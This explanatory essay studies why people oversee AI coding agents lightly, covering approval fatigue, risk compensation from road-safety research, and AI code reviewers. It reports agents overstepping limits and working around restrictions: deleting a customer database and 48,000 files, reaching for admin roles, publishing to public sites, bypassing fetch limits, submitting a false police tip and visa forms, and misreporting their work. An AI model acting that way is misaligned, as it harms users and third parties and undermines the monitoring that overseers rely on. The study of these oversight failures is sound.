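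#### Habit or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so a higher approval rate could reflect better code rather than less attention from reviewers.

They think habituation is the better explanation because comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so a careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments.

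An invented example shows the problem. A reviewer sees 100 changes, of which 40 contain a fault, catches 20 of the faults and approves the other 80 changes. A few months later, the same reviewer approves 90 out of 100. There are two ways this could happen:

- The agent has improved, so only 20 changes contain a fault. The reviewer still catches half of them, and 10 faulty changes get through.
- The agent hasn't improved, so 40 changes still contain a fault. The reviewer now catches only a quarter of them, and 30 faulty changes get through.

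In both cases, approvals rise from 80 to 90 and the faults the reviewer comments on fall from 20 to 10. Only a count of the faulty changes the reviewer approved would distinguish the two cases, and that count requires planted defects or a record of bugs found later.

The finding about experience doesn't settle whether repeated approval dulls attention. The same person often instructs an agent and reviews its work, so the code may improve as that person gains experience and learns to write better instructions, regardless of the date. Experience and date also rise together for each reviewer, and their effects are hard to separate statistically when half the reviewers have 17 reviews or fewer.

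The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them, but the records show only when each review arrived.

The study gives moderate evidence that experienced reviewers approve more of agents' work, and weaker evidence that they read it less carefully. Yu and colleagues didn't compare minor changes with major ones, so the study doesn't show whether a change's importance affects either. AIDev labels pull requests by type, so other researchers could check whether approval rises faster for documentation than for bug fixes, though the labels are unreliable.

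### Could minor tasks train a habit?

Even if a task's importance had no direct effect on how carefully people check it, minor tasks could still weaken oversight because there are so many of them. Most of the prompts that a person approves without consequence would come from these tasks, and the habit of approving might carry over to the few prompts that matter. A developer who has clicked "yes" 50 times while an agent tidied files might barely read the prompt before clicking "yes" again when the agent asks to deploy an update. This differs from a saved allow rule, which removes the later prompt altogether.

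Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue" in a team at Google. Developers who faced a constant stream of tiny approvals, such as single-line improvements, started to approve by reflex. This is an observation from the team's own work, without measurements, and Boonstra doesn't say whether developers also started approving more serious decisions by reflex.

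A similar transfer occurs with ordinary computer notifications. Habituation to one signal can spread to another that resembles it, which psychologists call *generalization*. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a single security warning afterwards and were less likely to heed it. Vance and colleagues attribute the effect to generalization rather than fatigue, and it depended on how much the warning looked and felt like the notification. A 2025 article with the same main title reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation also spread. It adds that giving warnings a different appearance, or requiring a different kind of response, reduces the spread.

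Permission prompts seem prone to this kind of transfer. In Claude Code, a request to run tests and a request to delete a database can appear in the same format, with the same answer choices. Plans look different and take more reading, which may help explain why users reject them far more often. An earlier study of security warnings tracked habituation over a week and found that slightly changing a warning's appearance led people to heed it 20 percent more of the time, according to BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*.

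If the habit does transfer, a trivial prompt takes a second to answer and also makes later important checks less valuable. In the earlier calculation, with a 0.01% chance of a $500,000 loss, a check was worth $50 times the share of dangerous actions it catches. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session, which makes the check worth $8.50, and 5% after 50 prompts, which makes it worth $2.50. If repetition caused that decline, 50 harmless prompts would have cut the value of the next important check by $6.

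Nobody appears to have shown that approving an agent's actions on minor tasks makes people miss dangerous actions on important ones. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, since its testers saw mostly routine prompts before the dangerous one. But all the prompts came in one session in the same test environment, so no one moved from a job they considered minor to one they considered important. People may become more alert when they make that move, which would break the habit of approving.

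An experiment could test this by giving some people a minor job with 50 harmless permission prompts and others the same job with five, then giving everyone an important job with one dangerous command in it. If the people who had seen 50 prompts missed the command more often, repetition on the minor job would be the cause. Some of the effect might be tiredness, so a third group would first answer 50 requests that looked nothing like permission prompts. If that group caught the dangerous command more often than the people who had answered 50 permission prompts, the habit of approving prompts would have carried over to the important job.

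## Do people check less because they feel protected?

People sometimes check less when they feel protected, but most of the evidence comes from road safety, where drivers usually offset only part of a safety measure's benefit by driving less carefully. The evidence for AI agents is still indirect.

*Risk compensation* means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. In a review lecture published in 2000, Hedlund describes it as the theory that we "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. Agents come with several protections that might have this effect, including backups, undo, sandboxes, passing tests and automated reviewers.

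Feeling protected is different from feeling that a task is trivial. A developer may know that payment code matters a great deal and still skim a change to it because the tests passed. The same developer may skim the results of a folder clean-up that has no safeguards, because the task seems trivial.

### When a company adds a guard

Suppose a company adds a guard that blocks dangerous commands, while the tasks and the agents' access stay the same. What happens next depends on why people were checking lightly in the first place:

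| Reason for light checking | Minor tasks | Important tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The task seems minor | No change | No change |
| The person feels protected | Little change, because there was little checking to begin with | Less checking as soon as the person notices the guard |
| Nothing has gone wrong lately | Gradually less checking, as the guard prevents visible failures | Gradually less checking, for the same reason |

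Risk compensation could therefore narrow the gap between minor and important work, by reducing the checking of important work.

Checking less can be sensible when a guard is in place. In the earlier calculation, checking the test-file clean-up was worth $25 because it might prevent damage to the customer database. A guard that stops 80% of those accidents reduces the value of the check to $5, which still exceeds its $2 cost. A guard that stops 95% reduces it to $1.25, so the developer can reasonably stop checking.

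Checking less because of a protection is a problem when the protection doesn't cover the harm. A developer who worries less about leaked passwords because the database has a backup is worse off than before, since a backup doesn't prevent leaks. Similarly, Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a model by Klebelsberg in which road safety falls when people's feeling of safety grows by more than their actual safety.

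### Measuring how much safety people use up

The offset is the share of a guard's expected benefit that fails to appear:

offset = 1 − (observed risk reduction / expected risk reduction)

The expected reduction is what the guard would achieve if people behaved as before. In a hypothetical example, a guard is expected to cut harmful runs from 10 to 2 per 10,000, but they fall only to 6. The expected reduction is 8 and the observed reduction is 4, so half of the expected reduction is lost and the offset is 50%. An offset of 100% means the guard didn't reduce harm overall, and a higher one means harm increased.

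The number alone doesn't reveal what people did. Suppose that before the guard, agents attempted 20 harmful actions per 10,000 runs and people caught half of them, which left 10. The guard should stop 80% of the attempts, leaving 4, and people should catch half of those. Several things could go wrong:

- People stop checking altogether. All 4 remaining actions get through, and the offset is 25%.
- People stop checking and also give agents riskier jobs or wider access, so that attempts rise to 30. The guard lets 6 through, and the offset is 50%.
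- People check as carefully as before, but the guard stops only 40% of attempts in real use. That leaves 12, of which people catch half. The formula again gives 50%, although nobody became less careful.

To tell these apart, a company would need records of how people checked and what access they granted, as well as a count of the harm.

If people catch very little, a guard keeps most of its benefit even when they stop checking. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, adding the classifier to the testers' checks would have stopped 800 more commands. If the testers had then stopped reading prompts entirely, that gain would have shrunk by only six commands, or less than 1%. More of the benefit would be lost if a more attentive person stopped checking. But for people like these testers, the larger danger is that they respond to the guard by giving agents wider access or riskier work.

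### Two theories from road safety

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that people offset safety rules. From the mid-1960s, US regulators required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that these features made accidents less harmful to drivers and so encouraged them to take more risks. In his model, drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. Driving intensely is less dangerous in a safer car, so drivers do more of it.

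The model doesn't predict how large the offset will be. Peltzman estimated it from US accident data for 1947 to 1972 by projecting how many deaths there would have been without the rules. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which implies an offset of about 100%. Vrolix reports that Peltzman also found a shift in accidents from drivers to pedestrians and an increase in accidents that damaged property.

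The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with *risk homeostasis theory*. He proposed that people have a target level of risk, which they accept in exchange for the benefits of an activity, and that they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this process to a thermostat. A draught may cool a room for a while, but the average temperature changes only if someone changes the setting. Under this theory, any safety measure that leaves the target unchanged should be fully offset in the long run. Lasting improvement would require changing how much risk people want to take, for instance by rewarding them for avoiding accidents.

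Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the danger at first and relaxed once they realized this. This pattern fits his theory, but also the simpler idea that people concentrate when something is unfamiliar.

Vrolix cites a more basic objection, by the researcher Rune Elvik, that the theory doesn't specify how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. If a safety measure permanently reduces accidents, a defender of the theory can always say the target must have fallen.

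### How much did drivers give back?

Peltzman's finding drew strong criticism. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted it with several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) then used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and found that the federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and an estimated 37,000 fewer deaths in all. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

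Crandall and Graham (1984), as summarised by Vrolix, extended Peltzman's data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and truck traffic. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. This partial offset seems more believable than Peltzman's full one. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* also notes that Peltzman's argument is inconsistent, because by its own logic pedestrians should respond to reckless drivers by taking more care.

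#### Seat belts

The results for seat-belt laws look similar. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain's law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, Evans and Graham estimated that such laws cut occupants' deaths by about 8% between 1975 and 1987. Where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. These groups differ in size, so the percentages can't simply be subtracted.

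A belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of dying by 40% to 50%, but a law only changes the risk of people who start wearing a belt because of it. If belts cut the risk by 45% and an extra 20% of occupants put them on, deaths should fall by about 9%, so the 8% does not imply a huge offset. Evans and Graham judged their result to be in line with what engineers expected, and rejected Wilde's theory on that basis.

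Studies disagree on whether wearing a seat belt makes people drive less carefully. On a Dutch motorway, people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster when researchers made them wear one, and later followed other cars more closely. But according to the encyclopaedia article *Risk homeostasis*, after a law in Newfoundland raised belt use from 16% to 77%, researchers found no sign that drivers there had started to go faster or follow more closely, compared with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Vrolix set out to summarise seat-belt studies that support offsetting, so that review probably makes offsetting look more common than it is.

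Researchers have also argued about bicycle helmets. In June 2002, the journal *Injury Prevention* published *The risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets* (Adams and Hillman, 2002) and *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews* (Thompson, 2002). Thompson's call for systematic reviews seems right for seat belts as well as helmets, because the literature is so divided that almost anyone can collect a list of studies that support their view.

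#### The Munich taxis

The strongest evidence for a full offset comes from anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels from locking. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

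The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take evasive action. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these differences arose because reckless drivers chose the anti-lock brakes. If the brakes would otherwise have prevented accidents, as tests at the time suggested, riskier driving offset about 100% of their benefit.

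Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was driving inattentively because they felt safer, which is the closest parallel to a developer who stops reading an agent's commands.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is another parallel because the driver has to supervise it. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using it hit a stationary queue more often than drivers without it. The system couldn't detect stationary objects, and the drivers had been told about its limits. The researcher thought the drivers expected it to handle the queue anyway. A developer may likewise know that a test suite doesn't cover file deletion and still feel reassured when every test passes.

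### When should we expect people to compensate?

Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises. Each suggests something about agents:

- *Visibility.* People don't compensate for protection they haven't noticed. Passing tests are easy to see, while a backup that runs at night is easy to forget.
- *Effect.* The measure has to change how the task feels or how risky it seems. Auto mode does this by removing most of the prompts.
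- *Motivation.* People need something to gain from being less careful. Developers gain time.
- *Control.* They need the freedom to change their behaviour. A company that requires a colleague's approval before any merge leaves less of it.

By these criteria, auto mode should lead to more compensation than a nightly backup would. Research on cars is consistent with this. Several studies in Vrolix's review found that drivers compensated more for measures that prevent crashes, such as better brakes, than for those that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers can feel brakes work every day. A classifier is like the brakes because it prevents the accident, and a backup is like the airbag. An undo button is harder to classify because it limits damage, as an airbag does, but a developer may use it ten times a day.

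Drivers who tend to break rules may be the ones who take the most extra risk when they feel protected. In national records from Israel, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets only when the records also showed parking tickets. These records can't show whether the systems caused the speeding.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the theory to systems that automatically reverse an agent's failed actions. It argues that such systems let agents guess and fail more often, because the developer who benefits from the speed doesn't bear the burden of the constant reversals. It proposes counting every reversal against the agent's reputation, much as aviation programmes record near misses. The paper reports no measurements, but its proposal would be useful even if its prediction is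 wrong, because a developer who sees that the system reversed an agent's work 40 times last week is less likely to assume that all is well.

### Working behind another checker

Unlike a seat belt, an automated reviewer does part of the person's job. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot.

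In one study, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where the students looked. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks on the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed five defects.

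Students working behind the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2, so the robot's partners missed about twice as many. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered nearly all of it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the robot's partners looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If the same thing happens in code review, it won't show up in logs of reviewing time.

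The second check still helped. Students working alone missed about 20% of defects, or roughly 4.8 of the 24 in a quarter of the session. If the robot's partners had been as attentive as students working alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8, but they missed 1.7. Lower attention therefore offset about 23% of the expected reduction in missed defects, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place.

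It's unclear what caused the drop. The students may have felt protected by the robot or left the work to it, or they may have grown complacent after it made no mistakes for three quarters of the session. A group whose robot missed defects from the start would have helped separate these explanations.

Cymek and colleagues also cite research finding that people in human teams loaf more when their partner does well and when the task seems to have little value. If that carries over to agents, an automated reviewer would reduce people's attention most on minor tasks, where feeling protected and seeing the task as trivial would reinforce each other.

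#### AI reviewers of code

For programmers, the closest test is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs, some of the time starting with an AI-written review. When they had one, they mostly looked at the code it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't increase, and they saved no time. They also felt no more confident, which counts against the idea that the AI made them feel protected. Searching less elsewhere could still lead them to miss a serious problem that the AI hadn't flagged.

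Evidence from workplaces doesn't show a clear fall in effort either. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no conclusive evidence that an AI reviewer consistently saved time or effort at the company it studied. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, covering 4,335 pull requests, and reports that pull requests took longer to close on average. Developers may have spent the extra time dealing with the AI's comments, some of which were wrong or irrelevant.

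By late 2026, nearly all the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had some experience of AI in code review. Between 39% and 46% used it to generate review comments with a person involved, depending on the use, and between 13% and 23% let it do so autonomously. They still had difficulties with the volume of code to review. We might expect those difficulties to have eased if people were leaving most of the work to the AI, though developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use it.

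Developers may rely on an AI reviewer more for some changes than for others. In a field experiment at the Swedish firm WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, but that this depended on how well they knew the code and on the severity of the pull request. This preference doesn't show how closely they then read the code. Comment counts wouldn't reliably show that either, because comments from machines can make human review look more thorough than it was, as Agarwal and colleagues warn.

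A better experiment would vary protection and importance separately. Every participant would review the same code change, with the same planted defect. Researchers would tell half of them that an AI had already approved it. Within each group, they would tell half that the code was for a live payment system and the rest that it was for a throwaway demonstration. They could then see whether the AI's approval made participants less likely to find the defect, and whether this effect was larger for the demonstration.

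### What 25% more pull requests can mean

Anthropic reports that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests. It gives no method for the comparison and no figures for review time or defects, so the increase doesn't show risk compensation, in which developers become careless because they feel protected.

Output could rise without anyone checking less. An agent that doesn't stop for approval finishes sooner. Busier developers, who would have shipped more anyway, may be more likely to turn auto mode on. Developers might also split the same work into smaller pull requests. Compensation would mean people reviewed each change less carefully, or gave agents riskier work or wider access, because they felt auto mode protected them.

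Doing more runs can offset some of a guard's safety benefit, but not much in this case. The guard described earlier should cut harmful runs from 10 to 2 per 10,000. If people now do 12,500 runs in the time they used to do 10,000, and each is as safe as expected, there will be 2.5 harmful runs instead of 2, which offsets about 6% of the expected reduction. Wilde would count this as compensation, since his theory concerns accidents per hour on the road, not per kilometre. But a company would have little reason to object, because it would get 25% more work done with far fewer harmful runs than the 10 it had before the guard.

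Anthropic's examples show that auto mode can either reduce or increase oversight. The robotics company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning, so people review the results but probably don't watch the agents work. At the payroll company Gusto, constant prompts had been pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. For an engineer who had already done so, auto mode added a check.

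Anthropic's rollout of auto mode could help answer this question. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Team plans on 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how review times, later bug fixes and granted permissions changed in the two groups while their defaults differed. If Team users began to review each change more briefly or grant agents more access, and Enterprise users didn't, that would be much better evidence of compensation than a rise in output.

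## Have minor tasks led to serious harm, and was anyone watching?

Agents doing small jobs caused serious damage at least twice in 2026. In most of the six cases below, it is unclear whether anyone was watching, and none shows that someone checked less because the job seemed minor. The cases are better evidence that an agent with broad access can cause a large loss while doing a small job.

| Case | What people asked for | What the agent could reach | Who was watching | How the problem came to light | Did low stakes reduce checking? |
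|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine coding task | The company's customer database, with the power to delete it | Unclear | The service went down for 30 hours | No evidence either way |
| Stock-options software, September 2026 | A rebuilt test environment | Live files and their version history | Unclear | The developer reported about 48,000 files missing | No evidence either way |
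| Billing access at Anthropic, reported August 2026 | Read-only access to billing | Roles with full control of a cloud account | An automatic classifier | The classifier blocked the action | Unclear, though the classifier covers small jobs too |
| Report upload at Anthropic, reported August 2026 | A report saved to an internal drive | A public code-sharing site | An automatic classifier | The classifier blocked the action | Unclear, for the same reason |
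| Police tip, July 2026 | Example tasks on random webpages | The open web | Unclear | Anthropic told the police 81 days later | Unclear |
| Visa forms, May and August 2026 | Apparently, form-filling on a practice site | The live government site | Unclear | Anthropic reported form submissions in October | Possibly, if staff expected a practice site |

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes the agent's task as routine. The founder, Jer Crane, reported that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

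When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It wrote that it had deleted the database to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whatever the real cause. It is better evidence of what Crane had requested, since he published the explanation and would have known if he had asked for a deletion.

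One of the rules the agent broke barred destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Someone had therefore anticipated the danger, which is weak evidence against the idea that the job seemed too trivial to need limits. But the rule was only an instruction, and the agent was still able to delete the database.

A person watching the agent's log would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. A permission prompt would have allowed more time, though most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command when prompted. So even if nobody was watching, it isn't clear that watching would have saved the database.

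Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. He may be right, but as a customer who had just lost a database, he has reason to blame the suppliers before his own supervision. Mallett also wrongly says that Anthropic, which only supplied the model, operates Cursor, so the finer details of this account deserve some caution.

### The test environment that led to live files

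In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that most of the work went well until the agent came to rebuild a test environment.

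The environment contained junctions, which are Windows pointers that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be in the current one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to.

The case resembles the invented clean-up of old test files, except that the agent damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history. Other Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. Anyone who had judged the job safe because Git kept old versions would have been relying on a safeguard that the agent could destroy.

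Reading the command beforehand might not have helped, because it probably looked like an instruction to clear a test folder. Only someone who remembered the junctions would have seen the danger. Watching the deletion would have limited the loss. If the agent worked at an even pace, it deleted about 470 files a second, so a person who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost roughly 4,700 files instead of 48,218.

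The evidence is one anonymous post, and SC Media UK relied on TechRadar's account of it. The developer may have been watching the whole time or have left the room.

### Near misses inside Anthropic

Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode's classifier stopped during the company's own work. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control over the cloud account.

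Someone who only glanced at the result would probably have missed this mistake, because the billing page would have worked for the person who wanted to see the bills. The extra permissions could then have stayed in place for months, available to that person and to anyone who stole their login. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to check which role Claude had assigned.

In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Here too, the user might have received a working link and assumed nothing had gone wrong.

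The third case is harder to call minor. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run programs) and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips (GPUs). Anthropic doesn't say what the user originally asked for.

The classifier blocked all three actions, so they caused no harm, and we can't tell whether a person would have caught them. Anthropic published these examples to promote auto mode and didn't say how many similar actions the classifier had let through. The number of blocked actions is also a poor measure of near misses, because some blocks are false alarms. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

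Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure". Someone asking for read-only access to billing could easily think this advice didn't apply.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

The fullest public account of agents misbehaving on routine work is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October. It covers four kinds of behaviour:

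- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch webpages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

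Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It also considered them much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Most of the October cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This helps explain how a small job can become dangerous. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential mismatch, and the agent with the report ran into a failed upload. Both users had asked for something modest, and each agent took the harmful action to get past the obstacle. A person who judges the risk from the request alone won't account for such obstacles.

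#### The false tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

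The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached them, they might have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person. There is no sign that anyone supervising the agent stepped in.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the agent submitted the tip. The police hadn't known about it until then, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they complained Anthropic took months to tell them.

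This delay of more than two months includes both the time Anthropic took to detect the tip and the time it took to report it. Only the first shows how closely anyone was watching. Anthropic may have found the tip in July and failed to disclose it until October, or it may have found the tip only in October, after a false statement to the police had gone unnoticed for almost 12 weeks.

The exercise was made up, but it had real consequences because the agent was connected to the open web. The agent needed no password or special permission, since anyone on the internet could fill in the form.

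#### The visa forms

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) appears to describe the same case. It reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August 2026 after practice environments failed to load.

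If that is right, the staff who set up the exercise may have thought of it as practice, in which a wrongly submitted form would have no consequences. When the practice site failed, the exercise involved a real government office. The repetition is also worrying, because either nobody dealt with the May submissions before August or their response didn't work. But Cross's article is a brief report from a small outlet, so these details are provisional.

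#### Did harmless-looking tests get less attention?

Anthropic's report attributes Claude's actions mainly to persistence. It doesn't establish how closely people were watching, or whether they would have watched more closely if the tests had seemed dangerous.

There is some reason to suspect that these tasks received less oversight because they seemed minor. Inventing tasks for random webpages sounds harmless, and the long delay suggests that nobody was reading that run's results closely. If Cross is right, the visa forms came from an exercise that people expected to happen on a practice site.

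But the number of tests could explain the lack of attention just as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

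At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read just the flagged transcripts. No company can have people watch this many runs, however important it thinks they are. Companies instead choose which runs to monitor automatically and what the monitor looks for, and low perceived stakes could affect those choices too.

The cybersecurity incidents also had a cause other than reduced oversight of minor tasks. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. If staff believed this too, they were wrong about Claude's access, regardless of how important they considered the task. The January incident went unnoticed until August even though cybersecurity tests are not trivial.

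Anthropic could find out whether perceived stakes mattered by asking staff to rate how harmful each planned test could be, then comparing how soon a person or monitor examined the tests with high and low ratings. Staff would need to give the ratings beforehand, since they would probably remember the tests differently after an incident.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is also changing Claude's training to make the model less likely to bypass such limits. Cutting off access protects outside websites even if staff misjudge which tests are harmless, but it rules out tests that need the real web.

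Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have caught the cybersecurity incidents, but it might have missed the false tip, because the agent in that test was supposed to have web access and filling in a form is not an attempt to escape.

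### What users notice and remember

Incidents that reach the news are unusual. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of cases, which they call delegation failures. In these cases, an agent carries out work in a way the user didn't expect, even if the result is correct. For example, an agent that repairs a test but also rewrites three unrelated files has failed in this sense.

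Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They drew up a list of failure types from 120 posts that described failures, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, which brought the list to 23. A classifier based on a language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. When it reported a failure, it was right 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

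Several types of failure resemble the incidents above. Agents acted outside the task in 7.5% of the reported failures, took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%, and bypassed a security control in 1.3%. In another 10.3%, an agent misreported what it had done, which is a problem for anyone who checks a small job by reading the agent's summary.

In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users took a survey. Each first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then read short scenarios about five of the 23 types and, for each, answered whether it had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

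Reddit turned out to be a poor guide to what these users had experienced:

| Type of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
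| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 types, the two rankings were essentially unrelated (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific delegation failure unprompted, and together they mentioned only 14 of the 23 types, although every type had happened to at least one participant.

#### Serious failures seem hardest to notice

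The types participants considered most serious were generally the ones they thought would be hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing security and exposing information as most severe, at 4.24 and 4.14 out of 5.

If this is right, a quick check would mostly catch the least serious failures. But participants were giving opinions about scenarios, and Mittal and colleagues didn't test whether people actually missed serious failures more often. Participants may also have rated some failures as serious because they seemed hard to notice.

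Only one of 14 participants reported an agent exposing private information, but others may have had a leak without noticing it.

In a survey of frequent users of AI agents, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that such failures are usually manageable. Or people with worse experiences may have stopped using agents, and so were not surveyed.

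A bad experience can also make people check more. After finding that an agent had made changes outside the task, one participant discarded them all and redid the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious, but began reading every set of changes before committing it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

People who had only imagined an agent failing were more likely to suggest restricting its permissions in the longer term, while those who had experienced a failure leaned towards giving better instructions or checking more by hand. Experience may therefore improve oversight without narrowing the agent's access.

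The study by Mittal and colleagues suggests that light checking may look safer than it is. But they didn't compare minor tasks with important ones, so the study can't show whether a task's apparent importance determines how closely people check it.

### What incidents leave out

People mostly report large losses. A company that loses its customer database makes the news, while a developer who restores a deleted test file tells nobody. Harm that nobody discovers goes unreported too, such as an administrator role that someone received by mistake and hasn't used yet.

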